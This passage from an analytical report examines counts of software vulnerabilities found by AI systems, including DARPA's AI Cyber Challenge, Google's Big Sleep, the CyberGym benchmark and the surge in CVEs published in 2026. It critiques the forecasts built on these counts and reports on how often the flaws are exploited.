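| Real flaws per repository | Semifinal | Final | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's count | 1 in 5 | 18 in 28 | 7.1 months |
| Without the systemd replay | 1 in 5 | 17 in 28 | 7.5 months |
| Count by Zhang and colleagues | 1 in 5 | 25 in 24 | 5.0 months |
| If the semifinal had produced one more find | 2 in 5 | 18 in 28 | 17.5 months |

The last row matters most because one more bug in August 2024 would have more than doubled the estimate, and if there had been no bugs that month, the doubling time could not have been calculated.

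Neither the raw nor the per-repository figure is adjusted for running time or budget. According to DARPA, each team received $5,000 in language-model credits for the semifinal, a tenth of what it could spend in the final. The semifinal systems also ran in a tightly restricted environment, while finalists managed their own cloud machines. More computing alone would likely produce more finds.

The code also changed between rounds. The semifinal used the Linux kernel, Nginx and SQLite, which are among the most heavily examined programs in the world, while the final included little-known healthcare software. Flaws also tend to cluster in the same program, and nine of the 25 that Zhang and colleagues list were in one PDF library, Apache PDFBox. Eight of the final's challenges contained no planted flaws and served only as places to look for real ones. The number of systems favored the semifinal,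 where nearly 40 could look for flaws, compared with seven in the final, although those seven were the strongest.

The 2.9-month figure mostly measures how much larger the final was. Seven months is more defensible, but too uncertain to distinguish fast from moderate progress.

### After the final

The real finds still needed the maintainers' acceptance. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit, managed the reporting and hired the security firm Ada Logics to check each find first. In *Hack to the Future*, OSTIF's account of the work, Woeste writes that the list had grown to 27 candidates and that the engineers reproduced all of them.

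Not all of the 27 were new security flaws. Some projects had changed the faulty code before the reports arrived, probably because the teams had already given them fuzz targets that exposed the same bugs. OSS-Fuzz had found one of the flaws earlier, but the project had not fixed it. Others were not security problems by the project's own rules. Apache POI, a library for reading Office files, warns users to expect any kind of exception when they process a document, so it does not treat a bug that merely causes one as a vulnerability. Such rules affect more than a few finds, because 14 of the 15 Java flaws that Zhang and colleagues list make a program run out of memory or stack space. Woeste does not report how many of the 27 the maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities, so neither 18 nor 27 is a count of accepted zero-days.

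DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software outside the contest. DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) described payments of $10,000 each, up to $200,000 per team. Cybersecurity Dive, which interviewed Carney, reported that by the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis, and had earned $830,000. That is exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, which suggests that DARPA checked and paid for each one. But the same article gives $10,000 as the maximum per project, which fits the total only if DARPA paid several teams for work on the same projects. The article doesn't list the 83 vulnerabilities, so outsiders cannot check them for duplicates or severity.

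The teams' own totals do not match the 83 either. Woeste credits Team Atlanta with 25 later finds and the finalist 42-b3yond-6ug with 22, and FuzzingBrain claims 62 in 26 projects. The totals for these three teams alone add up to 109, presumably because some finds were outside DARPA's scheme. FuzzingBrain gives the fullest breakdown. By February 2026, maintainers had confirmed 43 of its 62 finds and fixed 36. Its count is generous, since two of the six "vulnerabilities" it lists in the printing system CUPS appear from their names to be in CUPS's own fuzzing code. FuzzingBrain had also changed its method since the contest. A language model wrote the fuzz targets, and a conventional fuzzer produced the crashes, typically running on each target for 20 hours or more.

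## Forecasting from the counts

To forecast from the counts, people fit a growth rate to them and assume that the rate will last. AI systems found so few zero-days in 2024 and 2025 that the forecast depends mainly on where the series starts and ends.

### Extrapolating Big Sleep's finds

Google announced one Big Sleep find in November 2024 and a batch of 20 in August 2025. The formula applied to DARPA's results gives a doubling time of 9 × ln 2 / ln 20, or about 2.1 months. Fifteen more months of growth at that rate would give about 2,900 finds in November 2026.

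The starting value is weak evidence of the system's ability, because any series that begins at the first success begins at one. One find is also a very small sample. Even if finds arrived independently at a steady average rate, a single find would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an expected number anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. If the later count of 20 is held fixed, the doubling time could then be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.9 months. Those doubling times give forecasts for November 2026 that range from about 170 finds to more than a million.

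The final count depends on when Google publishes its finds. Big Sleep's public total rose from one to two between November 2024 and mid-July 2025, a doubling time of more than eight months. Over the next three weeks it rose to 22, if the August batch of 20 did not include the earlier finds, and the doubling time fell to about six days. Adding the 26 flaws that Google found with AI-written fuzz targets turns the growth into a decline, from 27 flaws announced in November 2024 to 20 in August 2025.

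Google has also not disclosed how much code the agent searched. If it searched 20 times as much in 2025 as in 2024, it found no more vulnerabilities per line of code.

The figure of 2,900 turned out not to be absurd. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings by its models to software maintainers, according to its disclosure dashboard. But those findings came from another company's models, and outside reviewers had not checked most of them. The closeness of the two numbers is also not evidence that the method works, because it could as easily have given 170 or a million.

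### Finds as evidence of capability

Forecasters have mostly used the zero-days found by AI systems to show what AI could already do, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does. This requires correct numbers but not a growth rate.

Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, argued that AI agents threatened to give attackers the advantage in computer security. They opened with three counts from the summer of 2025 and overstated each. They wrote that the teams in DARPA's contest had found "54 new vulnerabilities", but the organisers had planted all 54. They credited XBOW with "over 1,000 new vulnerabilities", but these were submissions, of which companies had accepted 433. They put Big Sleep's August finds at "dozens", although Adkins herself had announced 20.

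Correcting these figures weakens the essay's evidence on discovery but does not refute its argument, which also relies on attacks that had already happened. For example, Anthropic had caught a criminal using its Claude model to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much ransom to demand. The authors described their predictions about defence as speculation and gave no dates, so nobody can score them.

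### CyberGym

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, which removes the problem of unknown effort, but a high score may not carry over to real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does. The benchmark contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz. An agent receives a short description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and must write an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. GPT-4.1 succeeded on about 9 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-5 on 22 per cent of a sample of 300.

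The researchers then gave both models the current code of 431 projects and no hint of where to look. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and GPT-5 produced 56. After removing duplicates and examining the causes by hand, the researchers confirmed seven zero-days from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5, with four in common. GPT-5 had also scored higher on the CyberGym benchmark, which Wang and colleagues called "a reliable proxy" for real-world ability.

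Two models are weak evidence for that conclusion, since two rankings of two models agree half the time by chance. The order also depends on reasoning effort. GPT-5 scored 22 per cent at high effort, which the researchers also used in the open search, but only 7.7 per cent at minimal effort, below GPT-4.1. A chart of scores by model name could therefore show either progress or decline, depending on the effort setting.

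The study is more useful to a forecaster because it reports how much the models searched. GPT-4.1 found 1.6 zero-days per 100 projects and GPT-5 found 5.1, a comparison that nobody can make from Google's announcements. GPT-4.1 found 7 flaws and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both found, for a total of 25. This overlap allows a rough estimate of how many flaws the models could have found, using the method by which ecologists estimate an animal population from the number of animals they catch twice. If the two models' finds were independent, the total would be 7 × 22 / 4, or about 38. The true number is probably higher, because both models tend to find the same easy flaws.

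Agents working on the benchmark found nine more zero-days by accident, when they crashed programs in ways they had not been asked to. These flaws had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. When the researchers wrote, maintainers had patched ten of the 34 zero-days, and only four had CVE numbers.

### AI 2027's security forecast

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. The forecast has three steps and starts from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions. It doesn't use counts of zero-days found by AI systems.

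Dean fitted a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape and levels off, to AI systems' scores. He then converted scores into a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long a top team of five professionals would need. The fastest human teams had taken between 2 minutes and 25 hours on the Cybench tasks. Competition tasks are well specified and always have a solution, so Dean assumed that real hacking is harder and divided the horizon by five. A perfect score on tasks of up to 25 hours became a horizon of 5 hours.

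The curve is no help once scores reach 100 per cent. From that point Dean extended the horizon in line with another of the scenario's forecasts, the multiple by which AI speeds up AI research. These are his figures for the leading American company's best internal model:

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench score | 40% | 80% | 100% | – | – |
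| Hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Speed-up of AI research | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2 | 25 | 1,000 |

In the scenario, the horizon doubles about every five months until the end of 2026 and every 24 days in 2027. Hacking data supports only the first rate. The second comes from the assumption that hacking ability will follow research speed, so anyone who doubts the scenario's research speed-up has no reason to accept its hacking forecast for 2027. Still, the method avoids the worst faults of find counts, because the tasks are fixed and a company's publication schedule does not affect the score.

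### FIRST's forecast for 2026

The only forecast that can be scored against 2026 is the annual one from FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which covers all CVEs, whoever found them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026), the February forecast had a median of 59,427 and a 90 per cent interval from 30,012 to 117,673. The method missed the 2025 total by only 7.5 per cent.

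Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts CVEs by date of publication. The total rose by 20 per cent, from 39,718 in 2024 to 47,801 in 2025, which made a steady 2026 seem likely. The monthly count then climbed from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,223 in November, doubling about every five months. By 5 December the year's total was 109,348.

That is 84 per cent above the median and still inside the interval, but the total will probably exceed the upper bound before the year ends. At November's rate of 574 a day, it will do so around 20 December and end the year near 124,000. Publication would have to slow by 44 per cent for the total to stay inside the interval. Tallies differ slightly, but not enough to matter. In mid-November, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, had 100,222 CVEs for the year, and the website CVE.ICU had 97,664, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen,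 2026).

An error this large does not prove that the interval was poorly chosen. Its bounds are the median divided and multiplied by 1.98, which is consistent with a normal distribution for the logarithm of the count. Under that distribution, FIRST's forecast gave about a 4 per cent chance of 124,000 or more. The method's small error in 2025 was more misleading, because it showed only how well the method worked while growth was steady.

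FIRST's June update measured the year against a different baseline. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises the update as putting CVEs more than 46 per cent above the original forecast. The figure comes from data that one of FIRST's forecasters published in May. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, compared the 20,293 CVEs of January to April with 13,873, the sum of the February forecast's figures for those four months. All twelve monthly forecasts add up to 43,757, far below the annual median of 59,427, probably because FIRST modelled the months and the year separately. If the annual median were spread over the year in the same monthly pattern, the count at the end of April would be only about 8 per cent above forecast.

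Gamblin retrained a model on the data up to April and raised the year's total to 65,632. Publication passed that figure in September.

| Month in 2026 | February forecast | Revised forecast | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3,338 | – | 4,275 |
| April | 3,564 | – | 5,649 |
| May | 3,782 | 5,326 | 6,824 |
| July | 3,821 | 5,761 | 9,756 |
| September | 3,690 | 5,736 | 14,922 |
| November | 3,520 | 5,593 | 17,223 |

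Both models extended past behaviour and used no information about what new AI systems could do. Gamblin had such information, and his own judgement was better than his model's forecast. He wrote on the same page as the forecast that AI-assisted auditing would become "structurally significant" in the second half of the year.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

If the number of CVEs had kept growing at 20 per cent, about 51,000 would have appeared by the end of November. The actual number was 106,057, so that growth rate does not account for about 55,000 of them, or 52 per cent.

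In the first months of the year, the catalogue grew largely because of bookkeeping. Gamblin found that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, published 4,313 CVEs from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier, and that VulnCheck went from 26 to 837. Together, those increases roughly equal the growth of the whole catalogue over the same period. Gamblin attributed GitHub's rise to a larger team and to backfilling, or giving CVE numbers to advisories already published without them. GitHub described a surge in new reports, which Garrity quotes GitHub's Madison Oliver Ficorilli as calling "a systemic shift" because no single reporter accounted for more than about 3 per cent of the volume. But backfilled advisories would also come from many reporters, so that figure does not rule out Gamblin's explanation.

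Backfilling cannot explain the summer's rise in CVEs from large vendors. Epoch AI (2026) counted only high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla. In July these organisations published around 2,500, about five times the monthly record from before April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Microsoft's fixed 622, a record that the company attributed to AI. Mozilla's Firefox team had been using AI models to search for bugs since February, and Gamblin reports that one model found 271 old bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla published only 176 CVEs in the first four months of the year, so many of those bugs must have shared a CVE number or had none.

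Epoch AI cautions that some of the spike may come from more people looking for bugs, not only from better tools. Severity ratings also change after publication, and revisions have already raised the earlier monthly record from about 440 to 490. The Linux project began assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and gave them to thousands of bug fixes. This inflated the totals for 2024 and 2025, so the growth since then looks smaller than it is.

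Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* is the most sceptical analysis. The company tested each of the 100 most prolific numbering authorities and found that only 24 had sped up in the previous 18 months. It also found that the catalogue's growth had accelerated in October 2022, too early for AI to be the cause. But people have to assess each report and write each record, so an authority with a full queue can publish at a steady rate while reports pile up. The analysis also appears to predate the largest monthly totals, and a new test would probably find more than 24.

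Credits for individual flaws are weak evidence of how much of the growth AI caused. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about half a per cent of the year's total. Yet Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, quoted by Cornelißen, believes AI-driven searching accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing". Both can be right if most people who find flaws with AI do not mention it in the record. AI probably caused most of the growth since June, given the timing and what Microsoft and Mozilla have said, but no available data measures its share.

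Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco's threat researchers, Talos, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. The monthly increase shrank from 22 per cent in September to 14 per cent in October and 1 per cent in November. High and critical CVEs fell by 6 per cent in November, although 1,493 of that month's records had no severity rating yet.

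One flat month is weak evidence that growth has stopped, and there are reasons to expect more CVEs. Stenberg has found that running different AI models on curl over time keeps turning up different bugs, and the two models in the CyberGym study shared only four of their 25 finds. There is also a backlog of unpublished flaws. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported by early November, maintainers had patched 629, and Anthropic held tens of thousands of further candidates. CVEs from that backlog would keep appearing for months even if all searching stopped.

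### What the counts say about attacks

More known flaws does not necessarily mean more attacks, because attackers exploit few of them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) combined a list of flaws credited to Anthropic with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, giving 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, a looser category than flaws found by AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of these, or 1.3 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent of all vulnerabilities. Garrity concluded that AI-discovered flaws were no more likely to be exploited than others.

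The two percentages measure different things. The 1.4 per cent is 495, the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in the half-year, divided by the number of CVEs published in that period. Many of the 495 were old flaws. The 1.3 per cent is the share known to be exploited in a fixed group of mostly recent flaws, which attackers have had little time to use. Garrity notes that evidence of exploitation often arrives months or years late. The 1.3 per cent is also based on only 14 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7 and 2.2 per cent.

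His count of CVEs exploited early is more informative. About 200 were exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the figures he gives for 2024 and 2025, even though the number of CVEs published rose steeply.

Newer figures are less reassuring. Talos found that additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities had risen by 37 per cent in a year, while CVEs had risen by 105 per cent. Attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October release. Greig (2026) reports in The Record that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is a 67 per cent higher monthly rate. These totals include flaws that attackers first used after a fix was public, so they are larger than Google's counts of exploited zero-days.

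In November VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4 per cent. If that is a fresh calculation, exploitation has increased, because 1.4 per cent of 100,000 CVEs is about 1,400 exploited flaws, nearly three times the number for the first half of the year. Kovacs (2026) reports in SecurityWeek that Google found AI-discovered flaws more likely to allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on somebody else's machine.

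Google's analysts think exploitation may have risen because attackers are using AI to compare a program before and after a fix, work out what the fix repaired and attack users who have not installed it. They do not attribute the rise to a large number of new zero-days. The CyberGym results make their explanation plausible, since GPT-4.1 reproduced far more flaws when Wang and colleagues also gave it the crash details and the patch. A flaw found by a defender can therefore help attackers once the fix is public, and the risk depends on how quickly users install the fix. The median time from a CVE's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.
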